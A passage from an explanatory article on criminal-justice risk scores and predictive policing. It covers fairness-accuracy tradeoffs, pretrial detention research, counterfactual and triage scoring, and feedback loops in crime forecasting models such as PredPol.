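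Adjusting the model to satisfy demographic parity reduces its accuracy at matching the original ratings by 31 percent for Black people and 4.5 percent for everyone else. Records of who reoffended within two years show that the adjustment also reduces the number of Black people wrongly rated high risk from 63 to 2, and the number of others from 27 to 1. But it increases the number of reoffenders the model misses from 107 to 250 among Black people and from 124 to 171 among others. The paper swaps the names of these two kinds of error, but its interpretation of the results makes clear which is which.

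In total, the adjusted model mistakenly rates 87 fewer people as high risk but misses 190 more reoffenders, or about 2.2 more for each mistaken rating avoided. Since hardly anyone in either group still gets a mistaken high-risk rating, the model probably rates very few people as high risk. It achieves equality between the groups largely by giving fewer people in both a high-risk rating.

So this test does show a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, at least when accuracy is measured by rearrests. Whether the added fairness is worth it depends on what the 190 people did and how much harm a mistaken high-risk rating causes. If most of the additional misses were minor offences, or arrests that would not have happened under lighter policing, then Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that the usual accounts exaggerate the tradeoff. Rearrest records alone aren't enough to tell how many were. The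 two researchers' argument is a good reason to distrust the standard estimate of the tradeoff, but it doesn't show that there is none.

### How accurate are the scores?

Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. In larger studies of tools used in sentencing, AUCs range from 0.57 to 0.75. The scores therefore predict reoffending better than guessing, but they often rank a person who did not reoffend above one who did.

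In a 2018 experiment, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were right about 65 percent of the time, roughly the same as those of volunteers with no background in criminal justice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the volunteers probably did this well because they learned after each guess whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback.

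A tool can rank people well and still get the level of risk wrong. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the ministry's predictors on people who were in the prison and probation system in 2018. Most of the predictors gave reoffending rates close to the actual ones, but the two for sexual reoffending gave rates that were much too low. The ministry has since updated those two.

Evidence on accuracy across ethnic groups is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies in which American pretrial tools performed about equally well across groups overall, although three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. The reviewed studies mostly used the kind of standard Northpointe preferred, and might have reached different conclusions if they had compared false positive rates. Statewatch quotes an older official evaluation that found OASys less accurate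 for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white offenders.

More sophisticated software has so far made little difference. Most tools in use still rely on traditional statistics, and researchers who tried machine learning on the same data got mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because machine learning helps most with complex material such as text and images, while risk tools typically use a short list of facts such as age and past offences. A language model would therefore probably help most by reading case notes. Setchi and colleagues recommend using language software to extract information from probation officers' free-text records, but ran out of time to try it.

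### The UK homicide prediction project

Setchi and colleagues' study came out of the Ministry of Justice's attempt to predict who would kill. The project became public in April 2025, when Statewatch released documents obtained through freedom of information requests and *The Guardian* reported on them. In the documents, Greater Manchester Police agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The data covered mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, and the ministry expected these "health markers" to have "significant predictive power". The documents also referred to the project's "future operationalisation".

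The ministry responded that this was a research project, not an operational tool. It published the results in December 2025. The study covers 274,811 people who, before 2015, had at least one conviction and a completed OASys assessment. Researchers used more than 1,500 variables from prison, probation and police records to predict who would be convicted of homicide or other serious non-sexual violence over the next nine years. The base rate was 4.5 percent for men and 1.9 percent for women.

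The best model for men was correct for 93.5 percent of the people not in its training data, but a model that flagged nobody would have been correct for about 95.5 percent. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of a model's warnings that prove right, is a more useful figure. Setchi and colleagues report a PPV of about 1 in 5 for men and 1 in 15 for women. For people not in the training data, it was lower, at 18 percent for men and 4.5 percent for women. More than four in five of the men flagged had no conviction for serious violence after nine years. Some of them may have committed violence that never reached court, and supervision may have prevented violence by some of the others.

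The most sensitive data added little. No health variable was among the 100 best predictors for men, although psychological problems such as depression ranked eighth for women. The two participating police forces, Greater Manchester and West Midlands, had records on only about 8 percent of the people in the study, and adding those records did not improve the ministry's predictions. Violence in custody was much more informative. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

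The published study is consistent with the ministry's statement that it did not build an operational tool, but the work was always meant to inform the tools that the ministry does operate. Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison incidents to future predictors, and suggest that police forces could develop their own. They advise forces to limit these to people with convictions, because police records also include dropped charges and officers' subjective judgements. They acknowledge that acting on repeated incidents that never led to a charge could sometimes have prevented serious violence, but at other times would have been unfair.

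## Does acting on a risk score reduce harm?

Even a model that accurately identifies people likely to commit serious violence gives little guidance on what to do about them. Suppose a court has two defendants and one jail place. Over the next two years, including any time after release, person A has a 60 percent chance of rearrest if freed now and a 58 percent chance if detained. Person B has a 30 percent chance if freed and a 10 percent chance if detained. A court that ranks people by risk would detain A. Over a hundred such pairs, detaining every A would keep 2 people from being rearrested, while detaining every B would keep 20 from being rearrested.

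In the threshold rule, e is the share of the risk that the intervention averts, which is about 3 percent for A and 67 percent for B. Ranking people by p alone amounts to assuming that e is the same for everyone.

An accurate risk score sets an upper limit on what an intervention can achieve. If someone has a 5 percent chance of rearrest when left alone, detention can lower it by at most 5 percentage points. A low score is therefore a good reason to leave a person alone, but a high score alone doesn't show that detention would help.

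Past decisions can also distort the score. Suppose people like B have a 10 percent risk of rearrest if detained and a 30 percent risk if freed, and courts have detained nine in ten of them. The recorded rearrest rate for this group is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30, or 12 percent. A model trained on those records would rate B at 12 percent, which is the risk under the old policy and not the risk if B is freed. This is the same mistake as rating asthmatics safe because doctors had treated them intensively.

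### Outcomes that nobody sees

Court records show what happens after release only for people whom judges released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Leaving detained people out of the data doesn't solve it, because judges may have detained them for reasons missing from the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge frees 60 of them, and police rearrest 12, so the risk appears to be 20 percent. But the records are consistent with a true rate for the whole group anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the 40 detained people would have been rearrested, to 52 percent, if all of them would have been.

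Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that the file contains everything relevant that the judge knew, and therefore that detained people resemble released people with the same file. They can also use courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random, because a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have detained.

### Counterfactual risk assessment

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) takes the first approach, estimating the chance of a bad outcome if an agency does *not* intervene. The data come from more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. The bad outcome is another referral to the hotline within six months.

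An ordinary model learns from all the calls, including those where an investigation may have protected the child. The counterfactual model learns only from calls that staff did not investigate. Applying it to everyone requires three assumptions:

- Investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome.
- The data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and what would have happened without an investigation.
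- Every kind of case had some chance of going uninvestigated.

No test can confirm the second assumption. Coston and colleagues think it is reasonable here because they have over 1,000 facts about each call, which cover most of what the staff saw.

Coston and colleagues estimated what would have happened to every family without an investigation. By this measure, the counterfactual model was more accurate, and the ordinary one underestimated risk. To make the estimates, they started from a model's prediction and corrected it using the results for uninvestigated families, giving extra weight to the kinds of family that staff usually investigated. The ordinary model looked better when they compared both models' predictions with what actually happened, but that comparison is misleading because it counts a correct high-risk rating as an error if an investigation then helps the family.

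Another check used cases in which social workers later removed a child from home. If each model flagged half of all calls, about the share that staff were investigating, the counterfactual model would catch 73 percent of these cases. The ordinary model would catch just over half, about as many as flagging calls at random. This check assumes that social workers judge danger well, but it doesn't depend on the estimated outcomes.

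Ignoring the effects of intervention can also distort comparisons between groups. In an example from Coston and colleagues, a school offers tutoring at a time when only boys can attend, and every student who is tutored passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor appears to make more false positives among boys. Similarly, some of the "false positives" in the argument over COMPAS could be people whom supervision kept from reoffending, though nobody knows how many.

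Counterfactual risk assessment would correct B's score from 12 percent to 30 percent, but A would still rank first at 60 percent. Coston and colleagues designed their evaluation for agencies that aim to intervene in the riskiest cases, such as child welfare agencies. They note that it could be adapted to find the people who would respond most. That requires estimating what happens with the intervention as well as without it.

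### The triage score

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose a measure that covers both possibilities. For a choice between releasing a defendant without cash bail and requiring it, they sort people into four types:

| Type | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested if the court sets bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
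| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A triage score gives the probability that a person belongs to each type. An ordinary risk score groups "preventable" cases with "hopeless" ones, although bail helps only in the preventable cases. It also groups "safe" cases with "backlash" ones, although bail causes a rearrest in the backlash cases.

Nobody can observe a person's type, because a court can't both set bail and not set it for the same person. Even a perfect experiment wouldn't reveal how common each type is. Among people like A, 2 percent might be preventable, 58 percent hopeless and 40 percent safe. Or 22 percent might be preventable, 20 percent backlash, 38 percent hopeless and 20 percent safe. In both mixtures, 60 percent are rearrested without the intervention and 58 percent with it, but in the second the intervention causes the rearrest of one person in five.

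Imai and colleagues therefore estimate the average value of a whole decision policy instead of building a working triage score. Someone must first choose weights for new crimes, for the burden of bail, and for regret over setting bail needlessly. The estimate doesn't require knowing the mixture of types if the value is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each option. This means the weights can't include a special penalty for the combination of outcomes in backlash cases, where a person is rearrested *only because* of the court's decision.

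Imai and colleagues' data cover 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where a trial randomly determined whether the judge saw the defendant's PSA scores. The trial did not randomize bail itself, so to estimate its effects they assume that the case files contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the later outcome. This assumption is more believable than usual because the judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officer's account of the arrest.

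The PSA recommended releasing some defendants whose judges did not see it. Within two years, police rearrested or cited 14.0 percent of those given cash bail and 9.8 percent of those released without it. Bail may have raised the rate, or the judges may have correctly identified riskier people, so the raw figures need some adjustment.

The best policy in the study depends on the weights. The more the burden of bail counts, the more the results favour showing judges the PSA, because judges who saw it set bail less often. Considering outcomes under both options can also change the recommendation. For missed court dates, some weights lead to much less use of cash bail than a risk-only analysis with the same burden of bail. These results are calculations, and no court has tried the policies.

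Imai and colleagues acknowledge that with only two decisions and two outcomes, ordinary values assigned to each combination of decision and outcome can represent any of their additive schemes, so the four types are less essential to this result. The practical gain in Utah comes from estimating what happens under both options. The types would matter more to the calculation if judges chose among several levels of bail.

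### What detention does to later crime

Most of the evidence on how detention changes risk comes from the random assignment of judges. Suppose a strict judge detains 50 of every 100 defendants and a lenient judge detains 40 of every 100 similar defendants. If police rearrest 20 of the strict judge's defendants before trial and 22 of the lenient judge's, then the 10 extra detentions prevented 2 rearrests, or 20 per 100 extra detentions. The method assumes that the judge affects rearrest only through the detention decision, and that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

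*The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reviews several studies of this kind. The most detailed covers more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Detention reduced the chance of rearrest by 18.9 percentage points before the case ended, but raised it by 12.1 points afterwards. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the net effect, because police may rearrest the same person in both periods. In the published version of that study, *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018), detention had no net effect on future crime.

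One likely reason is that detention makes it harder to earn a living. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detained defendants were 9.4 percentage points less likely to have a formal job. Dobbie and Yang report an estimated net cost to society of $55,000 to $99,000 for each typical detention in the study. That estimate omits the defendant's loss of freedom, which would raise it, and any deterrent effect on other people, which would lower it.

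A court that measures success only by rearrests before trial would count the 18.9-point fall and miss the later rise. This is a specification error because the objective excludes later harm, so better predictions of pretrial rearrest wouldn't correct it.

Other American studies mostly agree that the benefit shrinks over time:

- In New York City, Leslie and Pope (2017), in *The Unintended Impact of Pretrial Detention on Case Outcomes*, also found that detention reduced rearrests while the case was open. An increase over the two years after it ended mostly cancelled this out.
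- In Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, a study that Dobbie and Yang cite found that assigning money bail raised the chance of a new crime by 0.7 points a year.
- Across three jail systems in two states, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025), in *Locked up and awaiting trial*, found that a week or more in detention raised the odds of an arrest or a missed court date by roughly 50 percent. For someone with a 20 percent chance to begin with, that would mean about 27 percent. They used statistical adjustment rather than random assignment of judges, so unrecorded differences between people are a greater concern.

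The judge studies apply only to defendants about whom judges disagree. In the Philadelphia and Miami data, these defendants were about 13 percent of the total, and they were much more likely than others to be charged with misdemeanours or nonviolent crimes. The results don't show what would happen if courts released people whom nearly every judge detains.

Detention also works better in some places. *Pretrial Detention and Recidivism in a High-Crime Environment* (Jaramillo and Mejía, 2026) used the same method in Bogotá, Colombia, and found that detention cut the probability of rearrest by 9 percentage points, or about 32 percent. The reduction was concentrated among repeat offenders and people accused of property crimes, and longer detention had a larger effect. Jaramillo and Mejía suggest that detention may have made punishment more vivid or broken up criminal routines and networks. Because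 detention did more to prevent rearrest in Bogotá than in the American studies, a court in either country that relied on the other's estimates would misjudge its effect.

### When whole groups go free

Studies of new laws include more than the borderline cases. In January 2020 New York abolished bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. *Examining the Impact of Eliminating Bail on Recidivism* (Koppel and Ropac, 2025) covers New York City's suburbs and upstate New York. It compares the change in rearrests among people whose charges were no longer eligible for bail with the change among people whose charges still were.

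The reform had no statistically significant effect on rearrest among all defendants during the first six months. Among those who already had another case pending, it raised rearrests by 6.6 points, but it had no significant effect on them after two years. Felony rearrests among all defendants were 2.7 points lower after two years, but that result is weak because the two sets of charges were already following different trends before the reform. The pandemic also disrupted the last three months of the study period.

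Koppel and Ropac also describe a related study that followed people across the state for 50 months under a later version of the law. Release tended to reduce reoffending among people with no recent criminal history and increase it among those with one, especially those recently arrested for a violent felony. So risk seems to provide some information about who responds to detention, although a person's risk doesn't always match their response, as with A and B.

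Studies with short follow-up periods are less favourable to release. California set bail at zero for most charges during the pandemic. *What Happened When California Suspended Bail during COVID*, a brief from the Public Policy Institute of California, reports that this raised the chance of rearrest within 30 days by 8.2 percentage points, from an average of 14.6 percent. The increase was concentrated in the first six days. It harms victims, but a 30-day follow-up can't measure the later crime that detention may cause.

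Kentucky automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, found that this cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the rate of rearrest before trial rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. This fits the limit on detention's benefits, since jailing a group can't prevent many rearrests if few of its members would be rearrested anyway.

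### Punishment that raises the next score

Detention can raise a person's future risk score even if it has no effect on their behaviour. In Philadelphia and Miami, it made defendants 14 percentage points more likely to be found guilty, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Tools such as the PSA count past convictions, so a defendant who is detained today may get a higher score after their next arrest than an otherwise identical one who was released.

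*Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, examines this process in sentencing. Using court records from Philadelphia and controlling for the usual predictors of risk, it finds evidence that incarceration makes later convictions more likely. This evidence is weaker than evidence from studies that use the random assignment of judges, because a judge may imprison people for signs of danger that the records don't contain.

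Laufer adapts a model called Pólya's urn to explore the long-run effects. In the simplest version, an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball, then returns it with another of the same colour. The chance of red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red draw and 3/4 after two. If red stands for a prison sentence, two people who start out identical can end up with very different records because of chance in their first case. Real sentences may not reinforce each other this strongly, but if they do so at all, a high score partly measures the effects of a person's earlier sentences. A court that treats the score as a fixed trait may then add to the risk it is trying to reduce.

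### When police act on lists of names

Police have also used scores to choose individuals to watch or visit. In 2013 Chicago's police department began piloting its Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a model rated at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. In an evaluation published in 2016, Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation compared people on the list with others who had similar criminal histories, backgrounds and social networks.

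People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators suggested that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened, so the arrests don't mean that the list led people to shoot anyone. The department had given commanders little guidance on what to do about the people named. The pilot therefore mainly tested a forecast without a clear intervention, and it doesn't show that a well-designed offer of jobs or counselling would fail.

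Chicago's police department later scored hundreds of thousands of people with newer versions of the model, which the 2016 evaluation did not test. It stopped using the scores in 2019. In January 2020, the city's inspector general criticized the scores as unreliable and warned that they could penalize people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, drew up lists of people it considered likely to break the law, based on arrest histories, other intelligence and analysts' judgement. Deputies then visited them repeatedly at home, often without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime, and fined families for things like overgrown grass. A former deputy described the instructions as "make their lives miserable until they move or sue." A *Tampa Bay Times* investigation in 2020 found that the programme had targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years,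 including children.

If a targeted family moves to the next county, the sheriff's crime figures may improve even though nobody commits fewer crimes. The newspaper found that property crime had fallen both in Pasco and in the largest nearby jurisdictions, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. These comparisons can't isolate the programme's effect, but they offer little evidence that it worked.

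Four residents sued in federal court in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. The sheriff's office, which had already ended the programme, settled in December 2024, admitting that it had violated their constitutional rights and paying them $105,000. More accurate lists would not have fixed the legal problem, because predicting that someone will commit a crime does not give deputies a right to harass their family.

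### Is prediction the wrong tool?

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, argues that failures like these are to be expected. Its critique covers pretrial risk scores but not forecasts of crime by district, which don't lead to decisions about individuals. Wang and colleagues chose their eight systems from 47 candidates found in 387 articles, reports and web pages.

"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to making decisions about people based on predictions of what they will do. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the recorded outcome may differ from the real goal, and the training data may come from a different population. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and errors fall unequally on different groups. People have too little chance to contest a decision, and they may change their behaviour to get a better score.

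Many systems other than risk scores have some of these faults. Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that fixing them would remove prediction's appeal. A score is cheap because developers can build it from existing records and sell it to many agencies. Measuring an intervention's effects requires more data or experiments, which may take years, and the results may not apply elsewhere. A proper appeals process needs staff, which reduces the savings. Wang and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on developers.

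Wang and colleagues also argue that prediction narrows the options. A forecast of who will miss court lends itself to deciding whom to jail, and draws attention away from ways to help people attend. Dobbie and Yang cite research showing that cheap text-message reminders greatly reduce missed court dates, which suggests that many people forget or don't know when to appear.

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, would instead use machine learning to find factors that researchers can then test in a causal model of why people offend. Unemployment, for example, may predict crime less well than a past conviction but still be worth tackling if it causes crime. Barabas and colleagues think pretrial tools should help judges decide whom to release and under what conditions.

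Laufer warns that ranking people by their response to treatment may lead courts to label some defendants as beyond hope and recommend confining them. A low expected response to counselling doesn't show that jail would work any better.

Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives have many of the same faults. Johnson and Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, argue that traditional rules often have vague goals, sort people into crude categories and go untested. Judges who don't use risk scores also have to guess what defendants will do, and their guesses are inconsistent and hard to inspect. Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test traditional rules too, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning.

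The best-known evidence for the defenders comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail in New York City. In their simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime. To address the selective labels problem, one of their checks relied only on outcomes for people who had been released. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched the detention rate of stricter judges.

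These gains are large, but "crime" in the main New York results means failing to appear in court. The simulations also treat jail as preventing pretrial failures and don't count any later crime that it causes. They show that an algorithm can choose whom to jail better than judges do if the only aim is to avoid failures before trial, but not that jailing those people reduces harm over several years.

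New York's reform partly supports each side. Legislators replaced judges' discretion over bail with a rule based almost entirely on the charge, and the early increase in rearrests was concentrated among people with another case pending. In July 2020 they restored bail for some defendants based on their criminal history, which is a crude form of prediction, so abandoning risk scores doesn't remove prediction from the decision. But the increase among people with pending cases was no longer detectable after two years, so even a correct forecast of who would be rearrested first was a poor guide to how much crime detention would prevent over the longer term.

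Defenders of risk scores have their strongest case when courts use the scores to identify people they can safely release, because detaining someone who poses little risk can't reduce that risk by much. A high score alone doesn't justify detention, because it doesn't show whether detention would lower the person's risk by enough to outweigh the harm of detaining them.

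## How can crime forecasts produce the data that confirm them?

Detaining someone hides what they would have done if free. Sending police to a place can instead add to the record, because officers notice offences that nobody would otherwise have written down. If software chose the place because of its past records, the new entries make the place look like an even better choice next time. This feedback loop can grow even if every entry describes a real crime.

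### Crimes as aftershocks

PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold one of the best-known programs for forecasting where crime will happen. The program divided a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and ranked them by risk for each police shift, using only the type, place and time of past crimes. Officers received a map of the highest-risk boxes and patrolled them between calls. Police still use forecasts of this general kind. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example.

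PredPol's mathematics came from the study of earthquakes, which often set off aftershocks nearby. Crimes can cluster in a similar way, since burglars return to areas they know and gang violence provokes retaliation. The model gives the crime rate in box r at time t as

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

μ_r is the box's constant background rate, and the sum covers all past crimes in the box, where t_i is the time of crime i. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. A burglary immediately doubles the predicted rate to 0.04, and about half the increase is gone after a week.

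*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a weakness in the comparison with earthquakes. Seismographs are everywhere, so they record an earthquake wherever it happens, but police records cover only the crimes that somebody reports or an officer discovers. The model therefore forecasts recorded incidents, which are a proxy for crime.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on lopsided police records. In 2010, police in Oakland, California, made most of their drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread much more evenly than arrests.

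They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. The records over-represented some areas from the start, and the forecasts did the same without any feedback.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20 percent more crimes in every place the algorithm flagged, and they fed those extra records back into the algorithm. As the year went on, it predicted a growing share of crime in the places it was already flagging.

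PredPol objected that it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Critics also doubted the estimates of drug use, which rely on where people live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's reply to critics, points out that the feedback result does not require those estimates to be right. Even if the records were representative at first, acting on the forecasts would make them unrepresentative. The result does depend on the assumed 20 percent increase in recorded crime. The simulation doesn't show how many extra crimes real patrols record, or how many they deter.

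### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show why the loop grows, a version of the urn that Laufer applied to prison sentences. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which district the officer visits. The ball then goes back into the urn, and another of the same colour is added only if the officer discovers a crime.

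The aim is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. The model assumes, in the police's favor, that an officer discovers crime in each district at the true rate.

Suppose first that the two districts have equal crime rates. The urn still doesn't reliably settle at an even split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, perhaps because of past over-policing in A, the split will probably stay close to 60:40 forever.

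Now suppose that a visit to A uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent of the time, so B has 52.4 percent of the crime. If the officer splits 1,000 visits evenly, the expected result is 50 discoveries in A and 55 in B, which matches the ratio of crime between them. But if the next 1,000 visits follow that ratio, B gets more visits as well as more discoveries per visit, and its share of new discoveries rises to about 55 percent. The same small difference in crime rates is counted again in every round. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives every patrol.

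The loop can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B will have only about 56 percent of the balls after 2,000 more recorded crimes, ignoring chance. The loop moves faster when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of actual drug use. The busier district should have received 57 percent of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending every patrol there.

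### Adding crimes that residents report

A resident can report a burglary whether or not the officer is nearby. To include such reports, Ensign and colleagues add balls for both districts every day, in proportion to their crime rates, as well as balls for whatever the officer discovers. The urn then settles at a point where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the balls already there. That share is

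x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

where s is A's true share of crime. To get κ, add the two districts' reporting rates and multiply by the weight on reports. Then divide by the difference between their discovery rates (B's minus A's) times the weight on discoveries. A large κ means that reports dominate.

With equal weights and crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, κ = 0.21/0.01 = 21 and x = 11 − √111 ≈ 0.464. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, κ = 0.4/0.2 = 2 and x = 1.5 − √1.75 ≈ 0.177.

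| Crime rates in A and B | A's true share of crime | A's patrols, discoveries only | A's patrols, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 0% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 30% | 25% | 0% | 17.7% |

Reports weaken the loop a great deal but don't end it. The first pair of districts ends up close to the right split, but in the second pair, A gets almost 30 percent fewer patrols than its share of crime would justify. This is a problem because, as Ensign and colleagues note, forecasting is most useful when districts differ. The split also depends on how discoveries and reports are weighted. If discoveries had nine times the weight of reports, A's share in the first pair would fall to about 38 percent.

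### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard a larger share of the crimes found in heavily patrolled places. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. Suppose A gets 90 of every 100 visits and both districts have a crime rate of 10 percent. On average, the officer finds nine crimes in A and one in B. The rule discards 90 percent of A's crimes and 10 percent of B's, leaving 0.9 from each, so the record correctly shows equal crime.

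A police force could instead keep every discovery and divide each district's total by the chance that the district was patrolled. That gives 9/0.9 and 1/0.1, or 10 for each district. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

Reported crimes need no such discount, because they don't depend on where the officer goes. The correction applies to the data that go into the forecasting software, so the software can stay the same. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones were still noisy but stayed around the true ratio.

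For weighting to work, the police have to know which crimes officers discovered and how likely each place was to get a patrol. Every place also needs some chance of being patrolled. If a department patrols only the top twenty boxes, no weighting can recover undiscovered crime in a box that officers never visit.

The strongest assumption is that discoveries and reports both track true crime rates. If officers stop and search people more often per visit in A than in B, A will still appear to have more crime after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if this assumption is wrong. The model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime.

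### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol argued that its forecasts relied on crimes reported by victims, and that patrols in the flagged boxes would deter crime and not just uncover more of it. The company's best evidence came from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a daily map of twenty boxes at high risk of burglary, car theft or theft from cars. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which.

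Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol boxes and days when human analysts did. On the algorithm's days, total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher. Researchers involved in this work had ties to the predictive policing company PredPol.

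This is evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests much more biased than they already were. It doesn't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps may have been just as biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. With only 169 arrests inside the analysts' boxes and 326 inside the algorithm's, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70 percent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76 percent in the algorithm's, a gap that could be due to chance.

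The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop. A loop builds up over months as new records accumulate, but the trial switched between the two methods from day to day. If patrols on the algorithm's days distorted the records, the analysts could have used the distorted records the next morning.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Relying on victims' reports removes one source of distortion but leaves another, because people in some places are less likely to call the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the city's 19 districts.

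Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained an aftershock model like PredPol's on the rest and used it to choose the 50 riskiest squares in the city each day. Usaquén had the highest rate of victimization and the lowest rate of reporting, and the model gave it only 20 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where people reported more, got 126 percent of the hot spots it should have had. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed about 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it.

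Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the corrected forecasts often picked the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate doesn't show which streets the missing reports came from. Akpinar and colleagues note that a full correction would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Some newer work avoids estimating the missing crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares an area's records with those of similar areas to find unusual reporting patterns, though these are only a reason to investigate.

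The Bogotá simulation has no feedback loop, since patrols do not affect its data. Its bias comes entirely from using reports as a proxy for crime. Ensign and colleagues' correction would not help, because it leaves reports as they are.

Under-reporting does not always favour the same groups. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults by Black people on Black victims had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing. A poor or minority neighbourhood could therefore get too many patrols or too few. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) examined 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts and found persistent race and income differences between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those it did not. Without knowing the true crime rates, nobody can tell how much of this difference was error.

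### Would the older method be fairer?

A police department that stops using forecasts still has to decide where to send its officers. The usual alternative is hot-spot policing, which sends them to places with a lot of recent crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using real crime records from Baltimore, Maryland.

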